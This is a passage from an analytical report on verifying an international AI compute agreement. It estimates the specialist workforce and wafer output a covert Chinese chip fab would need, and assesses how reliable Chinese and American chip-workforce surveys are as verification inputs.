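| Early 2024 | 20,223 (end of 2023) | 362,000 | 56 |
| End of 2024 | 19,186 | 421,000 | 46 |
| End of 2025 | 19,952 | 471,000 | 42 |
| Mid-2026 | about 20,300 | 487,000 | 42 |

SMIC added about a third to its capacity while its workforce hardly changed, so the number of workers per wafer of capacity fell by a quarter in roughly two and a half years. Automation can't explain all of the drop. The workforce had grown by 22 percent in 2022, which suggests that SMIC hired ahead of its expansion and then used the extra workers to staff the new capacity. Much of that capacity was also probably for 300 mm wafers, whose share of wafer revenue rose from 73.6 to 78.2 percent between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026.

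The decline since the end of 2024 has been slower, about 6 percent a year, and may be closer to the underlying trend. If it continued for five years, a checker who still used the old ratio would underestimate hidden output by about 27 percent. Regular measurements at declared fabs would correct most of this error, as long as the secret fab was no more automated than the declared ones.

The number of specialists needed per wafer should fall more slowly than the total number of staff per wafer, because automation has mainly replaced operators. Automation therefore also raises specialists' share of the workforce. If a fab with 2,500 staff, including 375 specialists, cuts 500 operators, the specialist share rises from 15 to 19 percent. A checker who still assumed 15 percent would then estimate only 300 specialists. Counting specialists directly avoids this error, but it would not help if software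 took over much of the work of tuning recipes and diagnosing faults, since a hidden fab could then make more wafers with the same number of engineers.

### Engineers on somebody else's payroll

Fabs also rely on people they don't employ. The companies that build lithography, etching and deposition machines send engineers to install them, and often keep some at the fab to maintain the machines. Other contractors run the gas, water and chemical systems.

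A shortage of these workers can delay a fab's opening. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people experienced in installing equipment in such a plant. Local construction unions objected to TSMC's plan to bring workers from Taiwan, and in December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement that reportedly allowed some specialists to come from abroad. A count of the fab's permanent employees would miss people who came only for the installation.

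Leaving out outside engineers makes the ratio of people to wafers too low. If 400 specialists on a fab's payroll work alongside 100 resident engineers from equipment makers, the fab needs 500 specialists, and the payroll understates this by 20 percent. This is the safer kind of error when setting a ceiling on hidden output, because it overstates what a hidden workforce could produce. It causes more trouble in the workforce balance, because experienced vendor engineers belong to the specialist pool. A checker who looks for them only on fab payrolls will list them as unaccounted for. An equipment maker could also lend engineers to a secret fab while keeping them on its own payroll, and no declared fab would lose anyone.

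The amount of outside help varies by country. American rules have restricted support for advanced Chinese fabs since 2022, and SMIC lists service support among the things that tighter controls could interrupt. A Chinese fab that has lost its foreign service engineers must train its own or rely on domestic equipment makers. It may therefore have more specialists on its payroll than a Taiwanese fab with the same machines, even if both need the same number of people in total.

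### Converting in both directions

If a fab needs r specialists per 1,000 wafers a month, a fab with a capacity of W wafers a month needs rW/1,000 specialists. U specialists unaccounted for could then run a capacity of 1,000U/r wafers a month. The table applies the three working ratios. Its last two rows use the invented country from the previous section, where the balance left 600 specialists unaccounted for, with an upper limit of about 2,380.

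| | Low ratio (4) | Middle ratio (8) | High ratio (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists needed for 50,000 wafers a month | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Wafers a month from 600 specialists | 150,000 | 75,000 | 37,500 |
| Wafers a month from 2,380 specialists | 595,000 | 298,000 | 149,000 |

The fourfold range of ratios produces a fourfold range in the estimated number of wafers. Better data on the number of missing people would not narrow this range, because the formula divides that number by the same uncertain r. A checker who wants a safe ceiling has to use the low ratio, which in this example gives 595,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's entire capacity.

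The damage is much worse if the checker also uses the ratio to estimate how many specialists the declared fabs employ. Suppose 4,400 specialists work in some fab, declared or secret, and the declared fabs can start 500,000 wafers a month. Hidden capacity is then

1,000 × 4,400/r − 500,000

If r is 8 workers per 1,000 wafers a month, the declared fabs need 4,000 people, and the other 400 could secretly produce 50,000 wafers a month. If r is 7.2, only 10 percent lower, that hidden capacity more than doubles to 111,000. At 4 it is 600,000, and at 16 it is negative, which is impossible. A small error in r has a large effect because it changes the estimated staff of every declared fab, and hidden capacity is calculated from the small difference between that estimate and the total workforce.

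If the checker instead counts 4,000 specialists at the declared fabs, the remainder is 400 whatever the ratio, and hidden capacity is between 25,000 and 100,000 wafers a month. The count would also give the checker a measured ratio for the country's declared fabs, in this case 8. How well that ratio fitted a secret fab would depend mainly on whether the fab resembled the declared ones in size, process and automation.

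## The smallest hidden fab that would matter

Estimating how many wafers the missing engineers could produce helps only if the checker knows how many wafers would be dangerous. That depends on how much computing power the wafers would yield, which researchers measure in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical arithmetic speed.

### How much hidden compute is significant

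In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and put off superintelligence until 2040. The group estimated that if China began diverting chips a year in advance, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute out of such a deal (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate, which makes no allowance for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

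Both figures rest largely on diverted chips, which come from ordinary factories and then disappear from the records. Diversion is a much faster way to get undeclared chips than secret fabrication. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A secret fab making 100,000 H100e a year would need more than six years to match that median.

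However, diverted chips wear out. A commenter on Plan A suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt a secret project that couldn't replace them. If that is right, a fab making 100,000 H100e a year could maintain a stock of 500,000, which is as much as the secret project has in the scenario. A fab making 1 million a year could maintain 5 million, well above the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates for the whole country.

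The amount of hidden compute that would matter also depends on the agreement. In the same discussion, a member of the Plan A team argued that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little advantage under Plan A, which lets the legal stock keep growing. They might give a real advantage if governments had dismantled the chip industry and the pause lasted for years, because the secret project could keep improving its algorithms while nobody else had the hardware to compete. An output of 100,000 H100e a year is therefore a reasonable lower figure for a strict agreement. A secret fab making 1 million a year would outproduce Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, whose 2026 output Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100e.

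The state would have to hide the chips as well as the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. The state would therefore have to spread a single year's output at the lower rate across at least ten sites to keep each one below that size.

### From computing power to wafers

The number of wafers a fab must start each month is

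W = C / (12 × d × y × p)

C is the target in H100e per year, and d is the number of dies (separate pieces of silicon) that fit on one wafer. The yield, y, is the share of those dies that end up in a working chip, and p is the performance of one die relative to an H100. Huawei's Ascend chips provide the most relevant inputs, since SMIC makes them on a 7 nm-class process that a secret Chinese fab would probably copy.

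Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies of about 665 mm² each. The number of whole dies on a round wafer is approximately

d = πD²/4A − πD/√(2A)

where D is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer this gives 106 − 26, or 80 dies.

TrendForce puts the 910C's speed at 800 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 performs 989 trillion, so a 910C has about 0.81 times the speed of an H100, and each of its two dies has about 0.40 times.

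The yield is the least certain input. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite a Financial Times report of a yield near 40 percent and a target of 60 percent. TrendForce adds that the yield had been 20 percent a year earlier. An analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated around 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Packaging causes further losses. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, while Epoch AI assumes 80 percent.

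With a die yield of 40 percent and a packaging yield of 75 percent, y is 0.30. Each wafer then provides 80 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 9.6 H100e, in the form of about twelve finished 910Cs. For 100,000 H100e a year,

W = 100,000 / (12 × 9.6) ≈ 870 wafers a month

The table repeats the calculation for other yields, always with packaging at 75 percent.

| Chip | Die yield | H100e per wafer | Wafers a month for 100,000 H100e a year | Wafers a month for 1 million H100e a year |
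|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 20% | 4.8 | 1,740 | 17,400 |
| 910C | 30% | 7.2 | 1,160 | 11,600 |
| 910C | 40% | 9.6 | 870 | 8,700 |
| 910C | 60% | 14.4 | 580 | 5,800 |
| Ascend 950 | 58% | 15.6 | 540 | 5,400 |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, has about half the speed of an H100 and uses two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve the yield. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

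y = e^(−Aδ)

where δ is the number of defects per unit of area. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that yields 70 percent on a 137 mm² phone processor would yield only 12 percent on an 800 mm² die. By the same formula, a fab that gets 40 percent on the 910C's dies would get 58 percent on the 950's. The 950 needs a newer SMIC process, though, which may have more defects, so the last row could be optimistic.

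These results roughly match a forecast by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which the report puts at 45,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025. At 80 dies per wafer and a 40 percent yield, making a million good dies a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month, or 6 percent of that capacity.

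If the published yields already include packaging losses, the fab needs a quarter fewer wafers than the table shows. But a new secret fab would probably start with worse yields than SMIC's, so the 20 percent row may be the best guide to its first years. Epoch AI also expects Ascend chips to trail Nvidia's by more in real use than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature, so a state that wanted the practical equivalent of 100,000 H100s would have to make more chips.

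The fab could still be small. Its 870 wafers a month would be about 4 percent of the 20,000 that TSMC planned for its first Arizona fab.

### Why the crew cannot shrink with the output

At the middle staffing ratio of 8 specialists per 1,000 wafers a month, a fab starting 870 wafers a month would need seven specialists. The low and high ratios give three and fourteen. Even a fab starting 8,700 wafers a month would need only 70 at the middle ratio.

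Seven specialists could not run a fab. Even the smallest line needs people who understand lithography, etching, deposition, furnaces, implantation, cleaning, polishing and measurement, and someone who can tune a plasma etcher usually can't repair a lithography machine. Someone also has to deal with faults at night, before waiting wafers spoil.

Unlike a large fab, a small one may own only one machine of a given type, so a single breakdown would stop the whole line. It also produces few failed chips for yield engineers to learn from, so its yield is likely to improve slowly.

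Koopmanschap and Barten name two obstacles to a covert fab, size and complexity. The conversion above suggests that complexity is the greater obstacle, at least for chips like the Ascend, which are well behind the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the size of the crew, so the table below gives an estimate based on assumptions about how many specialities a 7 nm-class line has and how it staffs them. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes nearly five people.

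| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialities | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cover for each | One process and one equipment engineer, each with a deputy on call | Both posts filled day and night | Both posts filled day and night |
| Engineers in these specialities | 40 | 95 | 190 |
| Engineers for yield and for fitting the steps together | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Minimum crew of specialists | 60 | 120 | 250 |

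For instance, the high estimate treats etching silicon and etching metal as separate jobs. Filling 40 operator and technician posts around the clock would add about 190 people.

Research fabs and pilot lines, where companies and institutes develop a process before building a full-size fab, are the closest real comparison. They start few wafers but need most of the same kinds of machines as a full-size fab, so nearly all of their engineers belong to the part of the workforce that doesn't shrink with output. Their headcounts can overstate what a secret fab would need, because pilot lines often employ researchers working on several future processes, whom a secret fab repeating a known recipe could do without. They can also understate it, because a research fab can close for a weekend, send wafers elsewhere for a missing step, or accept a batch in which nothing works. Under an agreement, a checker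 could ask a declared pilot line for a staff count by speciality and use it to replace the assumptions in the table.

Company plans can't provide a reliable estimate of the staff a fab needs however little it produces. A straight line through TSMC's plans for Dresden (2,000 people for 40,000 wafers a month) and Kumamoto (3,400 for 100,000) gives a total staff of about 1,070 at zero output. A line through its two Arizona plans gives a negative number, presumably because the second fab there was to run a harder process.

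The ordinary ratio would give the middle estimate of 120 specialists for a fab making 15,000 wafers a month. Below that output, the size of the crew depends mainly on the need to cover each kind of expertise. If a fab needed 120 specialists plus four for every 1,000 wafers a month, making 100,000 H100e a year would take about 123 specialists, and making ten times as much would take about 155. A state that had assembled the smaller crew would have little reason to stop at 100,000 H100e unless it ran short of machines, electricity or memory.

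A crew of 120 is also much harder to notice than the 400 people assumed for the hypothetical country with 20,000 specialists. The detection threshold there was about 3,560 people, almost thirty times the size of this crew.

### Memory, packaging, masks and repairs

The 910C also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory dies beside its processor. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. Producing 100,000 H100e a year would take about 124,000 working 910Cs. The secret project would use about 1.3 million stacks a year, allowing for packaging losses.

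That much memory would be difficult to take unnoticed from Chinese factories in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have enough domestic memory this year for about 240,000 of its Ascend 950DT chips, or roughly 120,000 H100e. A secret project making the same chip at the lower rate would need about four fifths of that memory. But Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to support around 1 million H100e a year for Huawei alone by 2028, so the same diversion would then take only a tenth of the supply.

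A separate secret memory fab would be larger than the logic fab. Much of the foreign memory in China's stockpile came in stacks of eight dies. Assuming 300 good dies per memory wafer, 1.3 million stacks would take about 2,900 wafers a month, more than three times the number of logic wafers. The fab would also need its own crew, because memory chips use different processes.

A state could avoid building a hidden memory fab by buying memory before an agreement began. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of American export controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. At the lower rate of use, China's total of 13 million stacks would have supplied a secret project for about ten years.

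A secret project could also use ordinary memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory, and transfers 1.6 terabytes of data a second instead of 4. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI sees a narrower use for it when a model reads its prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic and less data transfer. If the project used this memory, its H100e total would overstate how many useful chips it had.

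Packaging is probably the easiest part to staff. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging among the country's strengths. Most packaging engineers work outside fabs, so a checker who counted only fab specialists wouldn't notice if some packaging engineers went missing. The secret project would also need interposers, the pieces of silicon that connect processors to memory, but a fab can make these with older processes.

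Lithography also requires masks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. A secret fab copying a chip already in production could use a duplicate set from the declared mask supplier and would need few designers. If the fab made a chip of its own design, it would need access to a mask shop for every revision.

A fab needs people and parts for repairs for as long as it runs. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML's NXT:1980 machines, which China can still buy, can produce 7 nm-class chips. A state could therefore buy such a machine openly and move it to a secret site. ASML would not knowingly service it there, but domestic suppliers might. Huawei has created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment, and has spent more than $9 billion on machines for its own fabs and for reverse engineering. Parts could also come from old machines. Semafor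 reported that the Chinese team that built the prototype EUV machine used parts from older ASML models.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that secretly building a whole chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to reveal it. Their argument is strongest when every supplier must also be kept secret, since each one adds people who could reveal the project.

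### Drawing on declared plants

A state would have good reason to keep as few suppliers secret as possible. The table compares three arrangements, using the middle estimates. The figures for a fully secret chain include a memory fab with its own base of 120 specialists, plus an assumed 100 engineers for packaging, masks and repairs at the lower output, or 200 at the higher.

| Arrangement | Engineers for 100,000 H100e a year | Engineers for 1 million H100e a year |
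|---|---|---|
| Whole chain secret | 355 | 590 |
| Secret logic fab, everything else from declared plants | 123 | 155 |
| Extra wafers in a declared logic fab, everything else from declared plants | 7 | 70 |

Using declared suppliers cuts the number of hidden engineers by about two thirds or more, but it creates other discrepancies. Declared plants would have to supply memory stacks, masks and spare parts that no declared fab or chip accounts for. An inspector could check stock records for these gaps, and 1.3 million missing memory stacks may be easier to notice than 123 missing engineers.

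The third arrangement requires no separate minimum crew, because the declared fab already employs one. The ordinary staffing ratio therefore applies again, and seven extra specialists is plausible. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC will have an advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and 870 wafers a month is about 1.5 percent of that. Hua Hong's average output in 2025 exceeded its stated capacity by about 6 percent.

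The boundary between a declared and an undeclared fab may also be unclear. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. The United States has put one building on its trade blacklist and treats the other as a separate site, although they work as a single cleanroom. If a state declared only one building of such a pair, the undeclared one could send wafers across for the hardest steps and operate with much less than a full crew.

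Inspectors counting engineers would almost certainly miss seven extra people in a declared fab, so they would have to count wafers instead. Scher and Thiergart propose continuous monitoring of fabs with cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, to check that each plant has the capacity it reports and makes nothing unauthorised. They rate this as highly feasible and say it would need less than a year of preparation.

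## Surveys of China's chip workforce

In the invented example, most of the uncertainty came from the size of the opening pool. For China, the obvious source for that number is the talent white papers, reports on the chip workforce that ministry institutes, trade associations and recruitment firms publish every year or two. Their headlines are usually about a shortage, which does not enter the balance equation because an unfilled job adds nobody to the pool. But most of the reports also give or imply how many people work in the industry.

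### The official series

The series closest to the government is 中国集成电路产业人才发展报告, the report on talent development in China's integrated-circuit industry. According to 沈 (2021), the compilers of the 2020–21 edition include CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry; the China Semiconductor Industry Association; an alliance of microelectronics colleges; and Ambow, an education company. CCID also compiled a 2018 white paper with another body under the ministry, the Software and Integrated Circuit Promotion Center, according to Asia Times (2018).

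沈's account of the 2020–21 edition is mostly about teaching. Colleges are more interested in joint training than companies are, because companies fear that their trainees will leave for competitors. The account does not explain how the compilers chose companies, how many replied or how they adjusted for those that did not. Without those details, nobody can calculate a standard error for the series, so a checker would have to guess one.

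The choice of companies matters because there is no settled list. Simon, in *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China*, counts more than 2,800 chip design companies in 2021, but also nearly 15,000 registered semiconductor enterprises in 2020 and 106,000 new chip-related registrations in 2021. In June 2026, Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of the semiconductor association, said that 87 percent of about 3,900 design companies had fewer than 100 staff (每日经济新闻, *中国半导体行业协会魏少军：八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业*, 2026). State-owned companies are few and large. In a 2021 report by the recruitment firm 51job, which Simon cites, they made up 7.2 percent of employers but offered 35 percent of the jobs for new graduates. A survey that gave every company equal weight would mostly describe small private design firms and would cover big fabs poorly.

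Chinese reports usually divide the industry into design, manufacturing, and packaging and testing. According to 依然, in *JW Insights' white paper points to a severe shortage of IC talents*, the consultancy JW Insights forecast a need for 744,500 people in 2022, with 270,400 in design, 264,300 (35.5 percent) in manufacturing, and 209,800 in packaging and testing. These categories have no obvious place for companies that make equipment and materials, whose engineers a checker would want to count. A later JW Insights report on the city of Hefei includes equipment and materials companies.

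The Shanghai Municipal Government promised the latest edition of the city's own white paper to everyone who attended an industry meeting on 24 April 2026, but quoted no figures from it in *Shanghai to host IC HR summit* (2026). In October, according to 张's *2026工博会“国芯展”首秀，上海集成电路产业规模保持强劲增长* (2026), a city official said that Shanghai had more than 1,200 chip companies and nearly 40 percent of the country's chip talent. He gave no national total, so converting the percentage into a number of people requires a total from another survey.

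### The published totals side by side

Some other national figures come from outside the official series. *China’s semiconductor industry faces a growing talent shortage* (Che) cites a Peking University report. *Demand for IC talent trends upward in 2024* (Li, 2024) gives estimates by the chip company Arm China and the recruitment firm Beyond Consulting. JW Insights has also added up the staff of listed chip companies (Li, *JW Insights Report releases latest profile of professionals*).

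| Report | Year described | Main figure | Stated shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 white paper | End of 2017 | 400,000 people at work | 320,000 |
| Peking University | 2019 | None quoted | 300,000 |
| JW Insights | 2020 | 720,000 positions | 200,000 |
| Simon | 2021 | 541,000 people at work | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| JW Insights, 135 listed companies | 2021 | 456,600 employees | None |
| Arm China and Beyond Consulting | 2022 | Demand 199,300, supply 164,300 | 35,000 |

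The main figures differ by a factor of more than four, mostly because they count different things. Arm China and Beyond Consulting's supply of 164,300 is the number of résumés that job seekers submitted in 2022, including 47,300 from recent graduates. It would leave out an engineer who stayed at SMIC all year without looking for another job. JW Insights' 720,000 includes 200,000 vacancies, which leaves 520,000 people at work in 2020. Simon's figure for 2021 is 4 percent higher. These two figures and the 400,000 for 2017 form a plausible series, with growth of about 9 percent a year from 2017 to 2020.

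The 4 percent figure is a poor measure of the real error, though. The 2018 white paper forecast that 720,000 workers would be needed in 2020, the same number of positions that JW Insights later gave for that year. If JW Insights or its partners reused the forecast, their total is not an independent count. Simon's paper is a draft without references, so the source of his 541,000 is unknown.

The listed companies' headcount offers a partial check on Simon's total. Their 456,600 employees would be 84 percent of it, leaving only about 84,000 people for thousands of unlisted firms and for the foreign-owned plants that, by Simon's account, made most of the chips produced in China. The national total is probably too low, and the listed companies' figures probably include many people who work abroad or on other products.

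The shortage figures are even less comparable. The 2018 white paper's shortage of 320,000 is the demand forecast for 2020 minus the workforce of 2017, so it would have been real only if the workforce had not grown for three years. The headline of TechNode's *中国集成电路产业人才呈稀缺状态,去年底人才缺口达32万人* (2018) nevertheless dates the shortage to the end of 2017.

Other figures changed meaning as people repeated them. JW Insights' *Digitimes Asia* reports the 35,000 as a shortage in chip manufacturing, although the estimate covers integrated-circuit companies in general. Simon quotes the official report as expecting demand for 76,500 workers in 2023, almost certainly with a digit missing, since he elsewhere gives 740,000 to 760,000 for the same year. An October 2026 article, 张 (2026), *芯片人才市场“两头难”*, still gives a gap of 300,000, a figure that a Shanghai training alliance took from a white paper in May 2024.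 That is close to the 320,000 in the 2018 white paper, although the workforce grew by more than a third between 2017 and 2021.

### Working backwards from sales

JW Insights' forecast for 2022 did not come from counting anyone. 依然 explains that it rested on the industry's growth trend and on output per worker, which amounts to

N = S / q

where N is the number of workers, S the industry's sales and q the sales per worker. China's chip industry sold 1,046 billion yuan's worth in 2021. With 541,000 workers, q is about 1.93 million yuan. A forecaster who assumed a value 10 percent lower would get 601,000 workers, or 60,000 more, from the same sales.

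Sales per worker also vary a great deal within China. Shanghai had 30 percent of the industry's sales in 2025 but nearly 40 percent of its workers, so dividing the city's sales by the national average per worker would miss about a quarter of the city's workforce. Hefei had 32,000 workers and sales of 44.9 billion yuan in 2023, or 1.4 million yuan per worker. Dividing those sales by the 2021 national average would give only about 23,000 workers, 27 percent too few.

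The ratio also goes out of date quickly. Shanghai's sales of nearly 580 billion yuan in 2025 imply a national total of about 1,930 billion, which at the 2021 ratio would mean a million workers. But some of the growth since 2021 must have come from higher prices and from fabs making more chips with the same staff, and sales figures alone don't show how much.

A more basic problem with this method for a checker is that a secret fab reports no sales, so its employees are never counted in N. If the checker subtracted the people at declared companies from N, the secret crew would not show up as unaccounted for. Questionnaires have the same weakness, because a covert employer will not answer one. Questionnaires from before an agreement are still useful, because the future members of a secret crew were probably still working at ordinary companies that had no reason to leave them out.

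### How few of them are specialists

Applying JW Insights' manufacturing share of 35.5 percent to Simon's workforce figure of 541,000 gives about 192,000 manufacturing workers. If 8, 15 or 30 percent of them are specialists, the range estimated earlier for fab staff, China would have roughly 15,000, 29,000 or 58,000 specialists. The low and high estimates differ by about 42,000 specialists, enough to run more than ten times SMIC's total capacity at the middle staffing ratio.

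The group with experience of advanced processes is far smaller. At the capacity SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026, 60,000 wafers a month, the three working ratios give 240, 480 or 960 specialists. Even the highest figure is less than 0.2 percent of the national total of 541,000. These figures leave out people with relevant experience from Huawei's fabs, memory plants or research lines, and those who have left the industry. But even if including them tripled the highest figure, the group would be only about half a percent of the total. A 1 percent error in the national total would be about 5,400 people, more than the whole group.

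None of the white papers counts these people separately, partly because their readers don't need it. Colleges want to know which courses to offer and employers want to know what to pay, so the papers group workers by sector, education, job function and salary. Official job categories are no more detailed. 人力资源和社会保障部's *集成电路工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准* (2021), the national occupational standard, gives integrated-circuit engineers one code and three grades, from junior to senior. A database that recorded only the code and grade could not distinguish an etch engineer from a circuit designer.

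In the first nine months of 2026, 32 percent of the chip jobs advertised on the recruitment site Liepin asked for three to five years of experience and 30 percent for five to ten, according to 张. But these shares cover the whole industry, and design jobs usually dominate such data. In JW Insights' breakdown of the ten most common job types, design accounted for 48 percent of demand.

A published count of workers by process node would also be sensitive, because so few Chinese companies run advanced lines that the number would nearly reveal a single firm's staffing. SMIC depends on equipment that the US government could restrict further, so it has little reason to give a trade association that information.

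People in the industry may know more than the surveys show. An employee of a listed AI chip company told 张 that only 200 to 300 people in China had both ten years' experience as chip architects and a track record with large multi-die AI or graphics processors, and thought that leading companies had already hired most of them. Architects are designers, so a checker would not count them, but experienced hiring managers might be able to make a similar estimate for 7 nm process engineers. A guess by someone who knows many of these engineers is probably better than taking a fraction of a percent of an uncertain national total.

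### The United States as a control

American forecasts are a useful comparison for judging whether disagreement among the Chinese figures is a sign of concealment, because they describe an open labour market where companies announce their new fabs and the government publishes employment statistics.

Oxford Economics estimated that the American chip industry had about 345,000 jobs and would add nearly 115,000 by 2030. Its study with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, projected a shortage of 67,000 technicians, engineers and computer scientists by then, according to Semiconductor Digest. SIA repeated the 67,000 figure in its 2026 report, but it still comes from the 2023 model, according to 虎嗅网's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026).

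McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation (the charitable arm of another chip industry association) and the National Network for Microelectronics Education published a much larger estimate in 2026. The table compares SIA's figures with their main ones, as reported in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* (In Business Phoenix).

| | SIA and Oxford Economics | McKinsey and partners |
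|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 to 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
| Extra workers needed | 115,000 | 189,000 |
| Expected supply | 48,000 (implied) | 62,000 (32,000 implied by the larger shortage) |
| Shortage | 67,000 | 127,000 to 157,000 |
| Computer scientists | 20% of the shortage | 6% of the extra workers |

Most of the difference comes from demand, which is 74,000 higher in the newer study. McKinsey and its partners looked at more than $390 billion of announced investment that should come into use between 2026 and 2030, while SIA's model dates from 2023. The two studies also seem to cover somewhat different workforces. Computer scientists make up a fifth of SIA's shortage, whereas the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* reports that about 74 percent of the demand in the newer study is for manufacturing-related jobs.

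Shortage estimates also depend on assumptions about supply. In its 2024 estimate, McKinsey assumed that 52 percent of engineering graduates take engineering jobs and that 3 percent of those go into semiconductors, or about one graduate in 64. Raising the 3 percent to 4 percent would increase the number of graduates joining the industry by a third. McKinsey projected a shortage of 59,000 to 77,000 engineers and 0 to 69,000 technicians by 2029. The low end of the combined range was therefore 59,000, less than half the lowest figure McKinsey published two years later.

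Two forecasts for an open country can therefore differ by a factor of about two without any concealment. Estimates of China's shortage range from 200,000 to 320,000, a factor of 1.6, excluding Arm China and Beyond Consulting's figure, which concerns a single year's job market. This spread is no reason to suspect concealment, but it doesn't rule it out, because a crew of 120 would be too small to detect in numbers this large.

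Estimates of the number of people already employed look much more certain. SIA's 2026 report gives 342,000 direct jobs, within 1 percent of Oxford Economics' earlier estimate. But the estimates agree only when they use the same definition. Hunt's American data, which covered a different grouping of companies, included only 185,000 workers.

Even with open data, fab workers are hard to identify. Karsten and Koslosky started with a list of companies that run foundries and a list of manufacturing occupations, then used keywords for each production step to filter American job advertisements from January 2023 to April 2025. This left 3,441 advertisements from 31 employers, across 85 occupations. That is about 120 a month, while McKinsey and its partners forecast a need equivalent to more than 3,000 workers a month. The periods differ, and one advertisement can cover several jobs, but the filters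 probably missed a lot of hiring. A checker could apply the same filters to Chinese recruitment sites, but the result would be a sample of vacancies that can't be directly converted into a number of specialists.

### Who gains from a shortage

Many of the organisations behind these reports benefit when a shortage looks serious. SIA published its forecast with policy requests. Bloomberg's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026) reports a warning from McKinsey and its partners that new plants could face delays unless the industry pools its resources and government funding continues. In China, an education company helped compile the official report, and 51job, which sells recruitment services, worked on JW Insights' white paper.

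People with an interest in reporting a shortage can still be right about it. Average advertised pay for chip jobs in China rose 8.8 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Liepin's data, so employers do seem to be competing for workers. Wei, who was asking for better talent policies, also said that China is short only of the most skilled chip workers. Someone trying to exaggerate the shortage would be unlikely to volunteer, as Wei did, that the country has roughly enough low- and mid-level workers.

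If a survey's compiler exaggerates a worker shortage by undercounting the people already at work, the pool looks smaller and a checker has fewer specialists to account for. Inflating future demand does no harm, because the workforce balance does not include demand.

An agreement would give the state a reason to undercount its chip specialists. If China has 29,000 specialists, leaving out a secret crew of 120 would lower the total by 0.4 percent. The state could do this without inventing data. It could require six years' experience instead of five, or reclassify some equipment engineers as technicians, and defend either change as a technical improvement. If it applied the new rule only to the national survey while the declared fabs kept the old one, the number of specialists left after subtracting the declared fabs' staff from the national total would shrink further.

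City governments currently have the opposite incentive, to report large workforces, because these help attract companies. If their counts added up to much more than the national total, a checker would have reason to ask why. This comparison would stop being useful if the central government told cities what to report.

Surveys from before the negotiations are harder to manipulate, particularly if the checker can get the original company returns as well as the published totals. The checker could then measure the survey's bias by comparing the returns with a declared fab's personnel files for the same year.

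## Graduates, new colleges and departures from the industry

To keep a survey of the specialist pool current without repeating it, a checker has to add each year's new specialists and subtract those who leave. In China, new specialists are easier to track than departures, because the government has spent more than a decade expanding chip education and announces most of these efforts.

### A discipline of its own

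Chinese universities award postgraduate degrees within a state list of "first-level disciplines". Chip research used to fall under electronic science and technology. The degrees committee of China's cabinet voted in July 2020 to make integrated circuits a separate discipline, according to the 2021 brochure of Tsinghua University's School of Integrated Circuits (清华大学集成电路学院). The state news agency Xinhua reported the official notice on 14 January 2021. Simon explains that the new status gives universities an approved framework for designing courses and recruiting professors and students.

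Tsinghua opened its chip school in April 2021. At least 12 universities, including Peking University, set up chip schools that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductor self-sufficiency drive needs to strengthen development of talent and skills*. More are still opening. China Science Daily reported a new one at Shenzhen University in June 2026, and the Jiangsu outlet 紫牛新闻 reported another at Soochow University in September.

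A new college does not always bring new students. Two existing departments jointly built Tsinghua University's college, China Daily reported, and Beihang University renamed its microelectronics school. Soochow University's college has the same dean as its school of electronic information and appears to be the same school under a second name. A checker who counted new colleges would therefore overestimate the growth in graduates.

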